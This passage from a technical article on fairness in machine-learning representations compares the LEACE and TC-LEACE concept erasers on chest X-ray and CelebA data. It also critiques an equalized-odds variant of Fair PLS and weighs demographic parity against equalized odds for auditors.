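The LEACE vectors would pass two common audits. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the attacker's AUROC across all patients was 0.804, below the maximum of 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker's AUROC was still 0.771. In an audit of all patients, TC-LEACE would appear to leak more than LEACE, although the two leaked almost equally among patients with the same diagnosis.

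The methods differed most in usefulness. LEACE lowered the linear model's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. Comparisons between patients with and without a tube accounted for 73% of the loss under LEACE, as the theory predicts. TC-LEACE also did better on images without any tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.808, so its advantage did not come only from letting the model use the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Neural networks lost little under either method because they could still predict the diagnosis nonlinearly.

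Part of the leakage came from estimation error, which grows with the number of features per person in the fitting data. To isolate the rest, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the same vectors they released. After LEACE, logistic regression still reached an AUROC of 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with one. After TC-LEACE, logistic regression scored 0.502 and 0.483, about chance. The linear leakage that the incompatibility result predicts therefore does occur here, but it is small. Most of the remaining leakage is nonlinear, and a neural network still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

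They also tried subtracting the average difference between patients with and without a tube, which requires knowing each patient's tube status. This raised a neural network's within-diagnosis AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. The average difference included the effect of the diagnosis, so subtracting it separated patients with the same diagnosis by tube status. The lender who added 0.2 to everyone with S = 1 made the same mistake.

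These figures depend on few patients in one of the groups. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, yet comparisons involving them make up about half of the within-diagnosis AUROC. The researchers had also explored this dataset before fixing their hypotheses. Two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave a similar pattern, so it is less likely to be an accident of one representation.

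### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues used the 85 pairs of labels from their tests on celebrity photos (the CelebA dataset) to see how the results vary with the strength of the association. In one pair, for example, smiling is the outcome and high cheekbones is the attribute. Across the pairs, |β| ranges from 0 to 0.68. They tested each pair with four image encoders.

After LEACE, the attackers' within-outcome AUROC averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder, and 92% to 97% of the original within-outcome leakage remained. Neural networks that were not given the outcome scored about the same across all photos, so most of the remaining leakage is the ordinary nonlinear leakage that any linear eraser leaves behind. These figures are therefore weak evidence about the conflict between overall and within-outcome covariance.

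Logistic regression gives a better test of the theory. With CLIP, one of the encoders, a logistic attacker that knew the outcome had an average AUROC of 0.58. The average rose to 0.62 in the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, and the incompatibility result predicts such a rise.

The loss of usefulness also depended on the strength of the association. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, LEACE lowered a linear model's AUROC for the outcome by 0.031 to 0.039 through comparisons between groups, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. In the most weakly associated third, TC-LEACE was very slightly worse. Averaged over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not significant in the planned test after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE's within-outcome leakage was slightly lower than LEACE's.

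A developer can estimate the between-group loss from LEACE before using it. He and colleagues predicted this loss from the original vectors' AUROC within each group and the strength of the association. Across the pairs, the predictions explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the loss for linear models. On the chest X-rays, the predicted loss was somewhat too high, at 0.146 compared with a measured 0.128.

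### The equalized-odds version of Fair PLS

De-Diego and colleagues propose a version of Fair PLS for equalized odds. For each component t, it replaces the covariance with S in the penalty by the partial covariance

Cov(t, S) − Cov(t, Y) Cov(Y, S) / Var(Y).

This subtracts the part of the covariance that a linear relationship with Y accounts for. When Y is binary, Cov(t, Y) = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀), Cov(Y, S) = q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀) and Var(Y) = q(1 − q). The subtracted part is therefore q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀), the last term in the law of total covariance. What remains is

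(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁,

the weighted average of the within-outcome covariances. For the six applicants, it is −0.542 for Z₁ and 0.083 for Z₂, so unlike the overall covariance it detects the leakage in Z₂.

Covariances with opposite signs can still cancel in this average. Suppose a lender's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for people with S = 1 than for the other group among those who repay, and 20 points lower among those who do not. If both outcomes and both groups are equally common and Y is independent of S, the within-outcome covariances of the decisions are 0.05 and −0.05. The partial covariance is zero, although the decisions violate equalized odds at both outcomes. The partial covariance is also zero in the exclusive-or case.

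De-Diego and colleagues state that equalized odds will hold for any function built from the components. This is false, because the two within-outcome covariances can cancel to give an overall value of zero. Even if both were zero, only the average scores would be equal, and a cut-off could still produce unequal error rates. De-Diego and colleagues report no experiments with this version.

Kernel researchers have known about the cancellation for some time. *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) explains that zero conditional covariance is weaker than conditional independence, even when it holds for every function in a rich class. Joining Y to one of the variables fixes this. Ritov and colleagues join it to the representation in their test, and Liu and colleagues join it to the protected attribute in FairCOCCO. In the linear case, an analyst can add a column Z_jY for each feature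 Z_j. The partial covariance of that column with S is qc₁, so if the partial covariances of Z_jY and Z_j with S are both zero, c₀ and c₁ must both be zero.

Computing the squared covariance separately for each outcome is simpler. For the six applicants, it is 0.21 among those who repaid and 0.56 among those who did not. Auditors should report both values with the number of people in each group. To find the chance level, they should shuffle S only among people with the same outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, dividing each unsquared covariance by ρ_y(1 − ρ_y) gives the difference in approval rates for that outcome. Equalized odds requires both differences to be zero.

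For a numerical outcome Y, such as a crime rate, the partial covariance equals the average within-outcome covariance if the average of Z or of S changes linearly with Y, but not in general. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) accordingly describes a constraint on correlations as a weaker form of equalized odds, suited to linearly correlated data. An auditor can divide the outcome into ranges and examine each one separately, although some of the outcome's association with S remains within wide ranges.

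### Which value fits which aim?

The overall covariance is the right one to examine when the aim is demographic parity, because parity compares whole groups regardless of their outcomes. Ritov and colleagues give the example of places at public secondary schools, which schools often allocate by lottery because every family in the area has the same claim.

Parity is also easier to defend when the recorded outcome is suspect. An auditor who conditions on a variable accepts any difference between groups that is explained by it. If a lender charged women higher interest rates and more of them defaulted as a result, those defaults would count under equalized odds as a legitimate reason to refuse women. The within-outcome covariances could be zero even though the representation passed on the effect of the earlier discrimination.

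Equalized odds is easier to justify than parity when the outcome is reliable and its rates really differ between groups, because it then allows a perfect prediction and parity does not. He et al. warn that erasing race or sex from medical representations across the whole population can suppress real differences in how common a disease is. A hospital would do better to check leakage separately among patients with and without the disease.

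The lender uses its representation in several models, so it must repeat the within-outcome check for each task. For example, a check among people who repaid does not cover the fraud model, which has a different outcome. The overall covariance with S does not require an outcome, so the lender can compute it before deciding what the next model will predict.
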